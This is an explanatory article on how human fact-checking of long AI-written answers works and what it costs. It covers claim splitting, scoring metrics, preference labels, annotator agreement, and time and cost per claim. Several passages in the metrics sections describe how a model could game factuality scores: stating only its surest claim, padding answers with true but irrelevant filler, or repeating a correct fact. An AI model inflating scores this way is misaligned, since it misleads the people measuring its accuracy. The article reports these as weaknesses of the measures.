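# The cost of checking the facts in long AI answers by hand

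## What does checking a long answer involve, and who needs it done?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Many replies run to several paragraphs, such as a biography, an account of a disease and its treatments, or the history of a company, and contain dozens of separate factual statements. Models get some of these wrong, and the errors are written as fluently as the rest, so a reader can't spot them just by reading. Checking the answer means looking the statements up. Researchers do this to measure a model's accuracy, developers need it done when they train and test their models, and anyone who plans to rely on an answer needs it too.

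Take this biography of an invented person:

> Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala in 1871, who spent her career studying mosses. She taught at Lund University from 1903 and wrote a charming field guide that went through four editions.

Suppose everything in this biography is right except the birthplace, and Lindqvist actually came from Gävle. Calling the whole biography true would overlook the error. Calling it false is defensible, but would give it the same rating as a biography that gets her nationality, profession and century wrong. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an early method for scoring model-written biographies, illustrates the problem with two answers. Two thirds of the details are correct in one and a tenth in the other, yet a strict verdict on the whole gives both a zero.

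Judging an answer sentence by sentence is of limited help because one sentence can contain both right and wrong details. Lindqvist's first sentence counts as false even though four of its five details are right. Min and colleagues found that 40% of sentences in biographies by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, mixed supported and unsupported details. They also rejected a middle label such as "partly supported", because annotators (the people paid to do the labelling) may disagree about where its boundary lies.

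### The steps of checking

The way out is to check smaller pieces. An annotator splits the answer into short statements that each carry one piece of information, decides which of them evidence could settle, looks for that evidence, judges each statement against it and records a label. For the Lindqvist biography the record looks like this:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Lindqvist was Swedish. | supported |
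| Lindqvist was a botanist. | supported |
| Lindqvist was born in Uppsala. | not supported |
| Lindqvist was born in 1871. | supported |
| Lindqvist spent her career studying mosses. | supported |
| Lindqvist taught at Lund University. | supported |
| Lindqvist began teaching there in 1903. | supported |
| Lindqvist wrote a field guide. | supported |
| The field guide went through four editions. | supported |
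| The field guide was charming. | not checkable |

Eight of the nine checkable claims (89%) hold up. Automatic checkers, which are programs built on language models, follow much the same order. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a version in which one model splits each sentence into claims, a search component queries Wikipedia or the web, a verifier labels each claim by comparing it with the search results, and the program combines the labels into a verdict on the answer.

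Each step can go wrong in its own way. When an answer is split into claims, each claim has to make sense by itself, since whoever checks "She began teaching there in 1903" may see only that line. Models now split answers well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 machine-split claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 needed surrounding text to be understood.

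Claims can also depend on one another. Min and colleagues give an example sentence that lists television shows it says the singer and actress Ylona Garcia has appeared in. The sentence splits into eight facts. Their annotators marked four as supported and two, which said she appeared in two of the shows, as not supported. The remaining two facts stated that those two shows were television shows. These are presumably correct, but they don't belong in her biography if the claims that she appeared in the shows are unsupported, and the annotators labelled both irrelevant.

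Deciding which claims can be checked is easy for a biography but harder for an answer that mixes facts with advice, opinion and vague remarks. Some automatic checkers do this as a separate step. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one, VeriScore, that extracts only the verifiable claims from such mixed text.

Finding evidence can take a glance or a long read. A birth date is usually in the first line of an encyclopedia article. But one answer in Min and colleagues' data credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, and no single sentence in Wikipedia contradicts that. The claim was rejected because the article on Faye does not mention the film and the article on the film does not mention Faye. A checker has to go through both articles to establish this.

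Checkers still have to use judgement when they have the evidence. Two of Min and colleagues' annotators disagreed over whether Gerhard Fischer "is an inventor". His Wikipedia article has "inventor" in its title, but it also reports that somebody else had invented the metal detector, the device he is known for, decades before he patented it.

### Supported, true and complete

The table uses the labels "supported" and "not supported" rather than "true" and "false" because an annotator can only check whether a particular body of text, the knowledge source, supports a claim. "Not supported" therefore covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't address.

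A true claim can lack support in Wikipedia. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, searched the rest of the web, and found support for three. One concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention. Three in 30 is a rough figure from a small sample, and an encyclopedia's gaps are likely to be widest for obscure people. The age of the source matters too. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, a method for training models to be more accurate, checked claims against a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021, which would contain almost no support for a correct statement about 2023. They state that their labels concern support in Wikipedia, not truth in general.

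A source can also be wrong. Wikipedia's article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala stated that one film had won him "various" awards for a debut director, while a table correctly listed only one. An annotator who read only the sentence would have marked a false claim as supported.

Even a perfect set of labels doesn't show what an answer left out. The 89% for the Lindqvist biography is its precision, the share of its statements that are correct. Recall is the share of the facts it should have included that it did include. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but describes how she lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she regained it and became queen.

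Precision by itself is also easy to game. As Huang and Chen point out, a model could score very high by making only the one statement it is surest of. They therefore combine the two measures, following earlier work. Someone fixes a number *K* of claims that a reader would want. Recall is then the number of claims in the answer divided by *K*, capped at 1, and the combined score, called F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

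With *K* set to 20, the Lindqvist biography has a precision of 0.89, a recall of 9/20 = 0.45 and an F1 of 0.60. The answer "Lindqvist was Swedish" has perfect precision, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10.

This kind of recall counts claims whether or not the reader needed them, so a model can also raise its score by adding irrelevant ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a training method that rewards a model based on how many claims it makes and how many of them are supported. The reward rose with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but do not address the question. For every method compared that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler.

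### What the labels are for

The most direct use of claim labels is to measure how accurate a model is. Researchers ask several models the same questions, label the claims in the answers and compare the share of each model's claims that are correct.

Claim labels also serve as an answer key for testing automatic checkers. In *EAVer* (2026), for example, each test answer comes with a "gold" list of claims, each labelled supported or unsupported. A program matches the checker's own list to the gold list claim by claim, and the checker loses points for claims it missed and for extra ones. An error in the key counts against any checker that gets the claim right, so the quality of the human labels limits how well anyone can tell a good checker from a mediocre one.

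A preference label, by contrast, records which of two answers to the same question a rater thinks is better. The rater weighs accuracy along with clarity, tone, length, completeness and safety, but gives only one overall judgment. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct. It only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

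Developers use these marks to train models, usually in two stages. They first train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score that fits the raters' choices. The standard formula makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Raters compare answers instead of scoring them because people are inconsistent when they assign numbers, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). In the second stage, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

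No step in this procedure involves looking up a fact. Suppose a rater compares the Lindqvist biography above with a duller one that correctly gives the birthplace as Gävle, and picks the livelier one without checking. The training data then include one more case in which the answer with the error won, with no record of why. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point with a medical example, in which one comparison does not reveal how much the rater valued caution and how much brevity. A reward model has to infer such preferences from many comparisons, and it can get them wrong. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models trained on two sets of human preferences relied on shortcuts specific to the dataset, such as quirks of the model that had written an answer.

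In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another group marked specific errors in the same answers. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors also lowered it, but much less. The answers were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by 2023 models, so the sizes of these effects may differ for other material.

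Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, looked for the effect in trained models. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs without a reward model. In five of seven models, ordinary preference training raised the share of answers with noticeable factual errors, for instance from 18% to 24% in Qwen2-7B. They then swapped the two answers in every pair where the winner was less factual, and trained again in the ordinary way. The error rate fell in all five models on which they tried this, in one case from 8.0% to 3.6%. This is fairly direct evidence that the ordering of the pairs caused the additional errors. The size of the effect is less certain, because they had added synthetic errors to the data and rebalanced it, some of the original preferences came from models, and another language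 model (GPT-4o-mini) did the scoring.

### Agreement, and why it is not accuracy

Because so much depends on human labels, researchers usually have two people label some of the same items and report the agreement rate, which is how often their labels match. In an example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), two obstetricians sort the same 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, a rate of 85%.

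Some of that agreement would arise by luck. One obstetrician called 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If both had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would have matched on "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time and on "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of the time, 52% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement gets from this chance level towards perfection:

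κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters in fact-checking because most claims in a fairly accurate answer are supported. Two annotators who each labeled a random 90% of claims "supported" would agree 82% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

Neither number shows that the labels are right. Two annotators who open the same outdated web page will reach the same wrong verdict. They may also share a bias. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on model-written text, warns that well-known reasoning biases can mislead all or most of the annotators on a task. Hosking and colleagues found one such bias. Their crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, which they considered good. In a further experiment, they instructed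 the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers had reported too few factual errors, and they missed more of them when the text sounded assertive.

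## How many checkable claims does a long answer contain?

The invented biography of Marta Lindqvist contains ten claims in 35 words. Published averages for real answers range from about 11 claims to about 60. Some of these answers are longer or cover subjects denser in facts, but a good part of the spread arises because researchers split text by different rules.

### The atomic fact

Most of these rules build on FACTSCORE. Min and colleagues call each short sentence that conveys one piece of information an atomic fact. An answer's score is its precision, counted in these facts:

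*f*(answer) = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts.

A model's FACTSCORE is the average percentage of supported facts in its answers. Refusals are left out, which helps a model that declines when it knows little. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests for a biography. Every answer has the same weight, whatever its length. If Wikipedia supports 9 of the 10 facts in one biography and 25 of the 50 in another, the FACTSCORE is 70%, although Wikipedia supports only 34 of the 60 facts (57%).

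The formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come close to meeting the first and third assumptions. They still found exceptions, such as a disagreement over whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor and conflicting passages about Sajid Nadiadwala's awards.

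To save annotators' time, the team had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, make a first split of each sentence. They gave it worked examples to imitate. One of these is a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, who joined NASA's third group of astronauts in 1963 and was back-up Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission. The example divides it into eight facts, slightly shortened here:

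1. Collins became an astronaut.
2. He was in the third group of astronauts.
3. He was in the third group selected.
4. He was in the third group that NASA selected.
5. He was in the third group that NASA selected, in 1963.
6. He served as Command Module Pilot.
7. He served as back-up Command Module Pilot.
8. He served as Command Module Pilot for Gemini 7.

Facts 2 to 5 each repeat the previous fact and add a detail. Under the guidelines, annotators were to judge such a fact by what it adds, so a wrong year would lead them to reject only fact 5. Fact 8 omits the word "back-up", which makes Collins the pilot of a mission for which he was only the reserve. An annotator who rejects it is rejecting a claim the original sentence doesn't contain.

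InstructGPT split the text into facts, and human annotators corrected the splits before anyone checked the facts. The annotators divided facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so InstructGPT split too finely more often than too coarsely.

### How dense biographies are

After corrections to how the text was split into individual facts, the biographies that three AI systems wrote in 2023 averaged 26 to 41 facts each, depending on the system. One of the three, Perplexity AI, combines a language model with a search engine.

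| System | Words | Sentences | Atomic facts | Facts per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 111 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| ChatGPT | 155 | 7.9 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Perplexity AI | 151 | 9.8 | 40.8 | 27.0 |

Each system averages a little over four facts per sentence (4.4 for ChatGPT). A 500-word biography of the same density would contain 112 to 135 facts.

The density has barely changed since. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* gives claim counts for biographies written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, all models from 2024 and 2025. The biographies had 22 to 24 claims in 80 to 96 words, or 24 to 27 claims per 100 words.

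Length varies much more. Min and colleagues also collected biographies of 500 other people from 12 models, and had InstructGPT split them into facts without human correction. GPT-4's biographies averaged 60.8 facts. Those from two open models, Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 7B, averaged 50.9 and 17.4, and biographies written by people averaged 29.0. At the densities in the table, GPT-4's biographies would be about 225 to 270 words long. The uncorrected splits may inflate these counts a little. ChatGPT averaged 37.0 facts here and 34.7 when people corrected the splits, though the two sets covered different people.

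Facts that come later in a long answer also tend to be less accurate. For all three systems in the table, Wikipedia supported a smaller share of the facts in the later part of a biography than in the earlier part. Anyone who checks from the top and stops early will therefore overestimate the answer's accuracy.

### Other kinds of answer

Biographies are denser with facts than most of what people ask a chatbot for, and they contain little of the advice and opinion that FACTSCORE's splitting rules would also turn into "facts". *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state and includes the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. VeriScore extracts no claim from a line comparing a plant pigment to "a superhero cape".

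They applied this filter to GPT-4's answers to several kinds of request and recorded the median number of verifiable claims in answers from 16 models. The 500-word column below gives estimates based on the number of claims per sentence and a sentence length of 20 words, which is about ChatGPT's average in the biographies.

| Request | Verifiable claims per sentence (GPT-4) | Implied claims in 500 words | Median claims per answer (16 models) |
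|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a passage from a non-fiction book | 2.31 | 58 | 24 |
| Explain an object or concept in detail | 2.24 | 56 | 32 |
| Write a biography | 2.08 | 52 | 26 |
| Answer a history question from Reddit | 1.90 | 48 | 21 |
| Explain something in lay terms | 1.71 | 43 | 21 |
| General requests to ChatGPT | 0.92 | 23 | 11 |

Stories had 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence, or about one in a typical story of 34 sentences. This suggests that the filter works, since fiction should contain almost nothing to check.

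In the biography row, FACTSCORE's rules imply 112 to 135 facts per 500 words, while VeriScore's imply 52. Biographies contain few opinions for VeriScore to filter out, so most of the difference must come from the size of the claims. VeriScore counts "founded the company in 1993 in California" as one claim, where FACTSCORE would split it into several.

Claims outside biographies are often hard to split further. Song and colleagues compared 200 of FACTSCORE's biographical facts, which averaged 7 words, with 200 claims that their own method had extracted from lay explanations, which averaged 12. The gap comes partly from the two methods and partly from the subject matter. One of their example claims is that a 1968 karate title solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm that Norris won the title and had the reputation without knowing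 whether the title solidified it. Checking 20 claims in an explanation can therefore take more work than checking 20 in a biography.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, counted claims in shorter, more practical answers. Their dataset, JSFactCheckBench, turns misleading information from Japanese social media into questions, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. Eleven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave 170 answers to 85 questions. The answers contained 1,913 claims, an average of 11.3 each, ranging from 1 to 24.

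Three annotators also labelled each claim by its role in the answer. About 25% were main claims, which answer the question directly ("Calling an ambulance is generally free of charge"). Another 65% were supplementary, such as a remark that the hospital may charge for treatment, and 9% were irrelevant. An average answer therefore contains roughly three main claims, seven supplementary ones and one irrelevant one. Wrong answers to the question also count as main claims, because the label depends on what a claim is about and not on whether it is true.

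The annotators found 9% of the claims impossible to check in principle, even though the splitting procedure included a step to catch these. That leaves about ten checkable claims per answer. Whether a claim is checkable can depend on how specific it is. There is no standard for checking whether the Japanese government allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for international students, but a reader could look up whether the budget is 22.2 billion yen.

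Answers to prompts that ask for length are at the other end of the range. LongFact contains such prompts on 38 topics. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) compared the number of claims in each model's answers with the number of reference facts they gathered from the web. Multiplying their ratios by the average number of reference facts gives about 30 claims per LongFact answer for Llama 3.1 8B, 38 for GPT-4o mini and 60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The same calculation gives 14 to 32 claims per answer for a more mixed set of prompts.

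Gemini made about 22 more claims per LongFact answer than GPT-4o mini but covered hardly more of the reference facts (44% against 43%). The retrieved evidence supported 29% of Gemini's claims, compared with 39% of GPT-4o mini's. Both percentages are low partly because the evidence contained nothing about many of the claims.

Deep research reports, which a model writes after reading many web pages, can run to thousands of words. A report of 3,000 words has about 150 sentences of 20 words. At the 1.7 to 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence in the factual rows of the table, it would contain roughly 260 to 350 claims, or 670 to 810 with FACTSCORE's finer split. These figures extrapolate from much shorter texts and probably overstate the number of distinct claims, because long documents repeat claims. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, point out that an article with an overview, a body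 and a summary makes many of its claims more than once, and that splitting it sentence by sentence counts them each time.

### Why the same text gives different counts

The cleanest comparison comes from Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, who ran several splitting methods on identical texts. One set was the 157 ChatGPT biographies for which Min and colleagues' annotators had arrived at 34.7 facts each. The other was 200 answers by GPT-4 to LongFact prompts. Dividing their totals by the number of texts gives these averages:

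| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims per LongFact answer |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 21 | 26 |
| VeriScore | 23 | 53 |
| TriQua, whole claims | 23 | 50 |
| TriQua, details counted separately | 36 | 76 |

RefChecker reduces text to triples of subject, relation and object, such as "France – located in – Europe". TriQua starts from the same triples but attaches dates, places and conditions to them, and can count each attachment separately. (The figures in the last row include some duplicates.) The highest count for the same LongFact answers is almost three times the lowest.

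In an example from the same paper, a short text says that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore splits this into two claims and RefChecker into four. If only the year is wrong, VeriScore's whole claim about the population fails, and the text scores 1 out of 2. With RefChecker, only the triple about the year fails, so the text scores 3 out of 4.

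The finer split can remove context that a checker needs, though it looks fairer. One of RefChecker's triples contains only the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million. Somebody who looks that up and finds a higher figure can't tell whether the answer was wrong or was leaving out the overseas departments. TriQua checks the whole statement and then scores its parts separately. With one of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, this brought the scores for the biographies to within 8.2 percentage points of the human scores on average, compared with 9.2 points when each claim passed or failed as a whole. The gain is modest, and they note that biographies may suit their method better than other text would.

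Researchers sometimes choose a coarser split on purpose. *MedSNIP* (2026), a dataset for checking medical answers, uses different rules for different kinds of answer. In consumer health advice, a sentence that lists drowsiness, dizziness and confusion as side effects counts as three claims. In the discussion of a clinical case, a sentence normally counts as one claim, and so does a chain of causes. Both rules suit their purpose, but the resulting counts aren't comparable.

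Other differences are faults. Splitting too far produces trivial or overlapping claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* gives the example of "James was born in 1998", which a bad split turns into "James was born" and "1998 exists". A worked example in FACTSCORE's instructions turns a list of four football teams into eight facts by stating each team once alone and once with the words "during his professional career". Trivial claims are nearly always true, so they raise the score as well as the count. Overlapping claims give extra weight to whatever they repeat, whether it is right or wrong.

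SAFE, a 2024 automatic checker that verifies claims with Google searches, uses FACTSCORE's splitting instructions and has the same problems. Song and colleagues found that it had extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text and four claims about Longwood House from another, the first being that it is a place. Wan and colleagues found 39 faulty cases (68%) among the 57 claims that SAFE had extracted from a single 19-sentence answer. One answer is weak evidence about SAFE's failure rate in general, but it shows that the number of extracted claims can differ greatly from the number worth checking.

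The number of claims also depends on how a method makes each one understandable on its own. FACTSCORE leaves pronouns in place, as in "His notable film credits include *The Game*". SAFE rewrites such claims in a separate step, then applies a relevance check that also removes some verifiable claims. VeriScore gives the splitting model the neighbouring sentences and has it write self-contained claims from the start, which tends to produce fewer, longer claims. In a comparison with SAFE, three annotators preferred VeriScore's list of claims in 334 of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because annotators were asked to pick the list with the least uncheckable material, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

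When the model rewrites, it may add something that the answer never said. Liu and colleagues had a language model test whether each extracted claim followed from the original text. For the LongFact answers, 97% of VeriScore's claims passed, as did 99% of TriQua's and 93% of RefChecker's. When a claim fails this test, a human checker could blame the answer for an error that the splitter made.

The best tools for splitting answers into claims need only light correction. Wan and colleagues had people review the claims that their own tool had extracted from a benchmark of 400 answers. Per answer, the annotators kept 14.8 claims as they were, reworded 0.9, deleted 1.2 and added 2.2 that the tool had missed, which left about 18. They left 87% of the tool's claims unchanged. Other tools were further from the human count, VeriScore by 7 claims on average and SAFE by 14. But the annotators had started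 from the list produced by Wan and colleagues' tool, and people who edit a list usually end up close to it.

All this affects accuracy scores as well as workloads. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rescored the biographies that ten models wrote for the FACTSCORE study, using newer open models both to split the text and to check it. GPT-4 scored 50%, compared with 73% and 60% under the two original versions of the automatic score. The other models' scores all fell too, but their ranking hardly changed. Because Lage and Ostermann replaced the splitter and the checker together, their result doesn't show which of them lowered the scores. It does suggest that a change of method can make percentages incomparable while leaving the ranking mostly the same.

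The treatment of irrelevant facts has a similar effect. FACTSCORE counts them as unsupported. Annotators marked many of Perplexity AI's facts irrelevant because it often copied search results unrelated to the person in question. Excluding these facts and recalculating from the published shares of each label raises its score from the published 71.5% to about 85%. The same change raises ChatGPT's score from 58% to about 65%.

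### Should every claim count the same?

FACTSCORE's easiest assumption to abuse is that every claim counts equally. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) notes that a model could inflate its accuracy by repeating one correct fact. If the Lindqvist biography repeated ten times that she was Swedish, and the splitter counted every mention, its score would rise from 89% to 95% (18 out of 19).

Ordinary answers have the same problem in a milder form, because the main point of an answer may be only one of its many claims. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had GPT-4o write a paragraph in reply to each of 6,733 queries, then make two damaged copies of each paragraph, one that omitted the most important information and one that falsified it. When asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to, GPT-4o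 correctly named the Apache, and the falsified copy said Sioux.

For questions with a single right answer, the original paragraphs contained 22.4 claims on average. GPT-4o labelled 4.3 of these vital to the question, 7.7 somewhat important and 10.4 less important. The damage hardly showed in the ordinary score:

| Measure (single-answer questions) | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
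| FACTSCORE | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

FACTSCORE drops only slightly because one false claim among 22 lowers it by 4.5 percentage points. The observed loss of 6 points corresponds to between one and two claims. A reader who asked about Geronimo's tribe would consider the falsified answer worthless, yet it scores almost as well as the correct one. An answer that never mentions the tribe scores just as well, since precision doesn't measure omissions. Scoring only the vital claims gives the falsehood more weight but still doesn't penalize the omission.

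The measure in the last row of the table seems best at flagging damaged answers, but it also flags 45% of the undamaged ones. Some of those presumably did contain a mistake in a vital claim. Others may have been correct, but the reference documents didn't cover the point. GPT-4o did every step of this experiment, from writing the answers to ranking and checking the claims. The experiment therefore shows reliably that equal weighting hides a central error, but gives only a rough idea of how well the alternatives would work if people did the ranking and checking.

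According to the human labels in JSFactCheckBench, a quarter of the claims are main claims, so an overall error rate mostly describes the supplementary ones. Niwa and colleagues also found that automatic checkers were less accurate on the main claims than on the supplementary ones.

Setting the weights is harder. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic, then combine the two ratings into a weight. Wanner and colleagues leave the weights open, because they would have to reflect users' preferences and might differ between kinds of question. Equal weights do less harm in biographies, because a request to describe somebody's life has no single answer and it isn't obvious that an occupation matters more than a birthplace. In replies to open-ended requests like this, GPT-4o labeled 39%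 of the claims vital, twice the share for questions with one right answer. FACTSCORE's assumption of equal weights is therefore most reasonable for biographies, which it was designed for, and least reasonable for long replies to direct questions.

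## How long does it take a person to check the claims?

Reported times for checking one claim range from ten seconds to more than 15 minutes. Most of this roughly hundredfold gap comes from differences in the task. The fastest annotators are given a Wikipedia page and judge fragments of a sentence against it, while the slowest have to search the scientific literature for evidence on a whole sentence.

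### Checking biographies against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues describe step by step how they checked biographies, and they report the hours and money it took. They chose 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, considering only people who have a Wikipedia article. They sorted the candidates into 20 groups by region and prominence, then drew evenly from the groups so that obscure people were as well represented as famous ones. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity AI for a biography of each person and had 505 biographies after removing refusals.

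One group of annotators corrected InstructGPT's splits, and a second group checked the facts. All were freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace, who earned $15 to $25 an hour and had passed a two-hour qualification test. For the second group, the team hired only people who listed fact-checking as their expertise.

Each checking task covered all the biographies of one person, normally three. The annotator skimmed the text, then went through it sentence by sentence, labelling the facts listed under each one. Facts that clearly had nothing to do with the person were labelled "irrelevant" and needed no lookup. For the rest, the annotator searched English Wikipedia, moving between articles where necessary, and chose "supported" only after finding text that showed the fact was definitely correct. All other relevant facts were labelled "not supported".

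Annotators couldn't simply look up each fact, because they had to read it in the context of its original sentence. For example, one sentence states that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while she was at Sorbonne University. The fact taken from it, that she was at the Sorbonne, counts as supported only if she was there when she won. Annotators also had to reject half-truths. "Liz Taylor and Richard Burton divorced" is literally true, but the couple later remarried, so annotators had to reject it unless a later sentence mentioned the remarriage.

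The times that Min and colleagues report cover some editing as well as checking, because the same annotators also corrected the text. They fixed errors and deleted sentences that were entirely wrong, but did not add information just to make the biography more complete. An edit could change the label of a later statement. In one example, a biography names the wrong film as the actor Brad Johnson's first, and the annotator corrects it to *Nam Angels*. If the next sentence says that he also appeared in *Nam Angels*, the annotator has to mark that true statement irrelevant, because it now repeats the corrected sentence.

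### What the biographies cost

The second group took an average of 25 minutes per task, or 76 hours for all 183 tasks. Min and colleagues give the same total, so their figure seems to leave out the correction of the splits, the qualification tests and the second round of labelling that a tenth of the tasks received to measure agreement. The tasks covered 505 biographies containing about 17,000 facts, so the average was 9 minutes per biography and 16 seconds per fact.

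The cost, which Min and colleagues put at $4 per biography, gives a rougher estimate of the time. If all of it went on wages, it paid for 9.6 minutes of work at $25 an hour or 16 minutes at $15. ChatGPT's biographies had 34.7 facts on average, so that is 17 to 28 seconds per fact. The low end agrees with the reported hours. The whole job cost about $2,000, or $26 for each of the 76 hours, so either the checkers earned the top rate or some of the money paid for other things, such as correcting the splits.

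Checking the 6,500 automatically scored biographies by hand would have cost $26,000, at $4 each. (The paper's conclusion gives $65,000, but that would be $10 per biography and doesn't fit the other figures.) The $26,000 estimate ignores refusals and the large differences in length between the biographies. In total, the biographies contain about 196,000 facts. The original 17,000 facts cost 12 cents each to check, and at that price all 196,000 would cost about $23,000. At 16 seconds each, labelling them would take one person some 870 hours, or five months of full-time work. A single GPT-4 biography, with 61 facts, would take 16 minutes and cost about $7.

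Several features of the design explain the low price of twelve cents per fact. Everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia article and no other source counted, so the annotators always knew where to look. They read each article once for up to three biographies, or about 93 facts, because Min and colleagues found that this grouping saved time overall. Splitting the biographies into facts by machine also saved time, and nine tenths of the tasks went to only one checker. Between 10% and 16% of the facts, depending on the system, were irrelevant. Checking biographies takes no specialist knowledge, so the team could hire general fact-checkers.

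Checking a fact takes 16 seconds on average, but some facts take longer. Checking Julia Faye's supposed part in *Cleopatra*, for example, requires a search through two articles. Other facts take almost no time once the right article is open. Min and colleagues split a sentence about the footballer Thierry Henry into five facts: his date of birth, his nationality, and his work as a coach, pundit and player. A person can check all five from the opening lines of an encyclopedia article.

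### Faster and slower checks elsewhere

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) reports the fastest rate, about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. MUCH is a dataset for testing methods that estimate how certain a model is about each part of its answer. The answers are short replies to factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German, and two people fluent in all four languages labelled a sample of them. For each question, they received three passages of about a paragraph each from a Wikipedia page that contained the answer, along with the page's infobox (its summary table). They could open any other Wikipedia page, and sometimes had to when a model gave an unexpected answer that might still be right.

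These claims are smaller than atomic facts. A program cuts the answer at punctuation marks and common words such as "the" and "was", and the pieces average 18 characters. If a model answers that the first Carolingian king was Clovis, the annotator rejects only the piece containing "Clovis". The first piece, "The first Carolingian king", contains nothing to look up.

Much of the difference between 10 and 16 seconds reflects how finely each study divided the text, because the two groups of checkers worked at similar speeds per word. An average answer in MUCH has 5.3 pieces and 97 characters, or about 16 words, and would take 55 seconds to check, which is between three and four seconds per word. The checkers of the biographies needed about four seconds per word.

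One person would have needed about 100 hours to label the 34,145 pieces in the full collection, even at ten seconds each. Dentan and colleagues instead had two OpenAI models label them all for about $50.

Checking claims against the web is much slower. The JSFactCheckBench annotators, three native speakers working for a professional annotation company in Japan, took three minutes per label. Niwa and colleagues report 294 hours for 5,856 labels, three for each of 1,952 claims. They paid $14,632, which is $2.50 per label and $7.50 per claim. Checking an average answer, which had about 11 claims, took 1.7 hours of combined annotator time and cost $86. A biography in the FACTSCORE study had three times as many facts but cost $4 to check.

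A model turned each claim into a search query, and a program kept up to ten of the results, so the annotators did not search the web themselves. All the results came from a list of 1,397 approved domains, such as government sites, newspapers and listed companies. The annotators read the question and the whole answer, then opened the pages in order until they had enough evidence to judge the claim. For each claim, they recorded whether it was correct, how important it was to the question, the address of the page used, the relevant passage and the time. If the claim was wrong, they also marked the smallest stretch of text that would have to change to correct it.

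Niwa and colleagues kept the time down by excluding PDF files, which could run to dozens of pages. Annotators also skipped pages that required a login or payment, and did not follow links to other pages. Official reports and statistics often come as PDFs, so excluding these files may have left some claims unsettled.

One such label cost 21 times as much as a label in the biography study because it took 11 times as long and each hour cost nearly twice as much ($50 against $26). The $50 is what the company charged, so the annotators presumably earned less. Having three people label every claim then tripled the cost.

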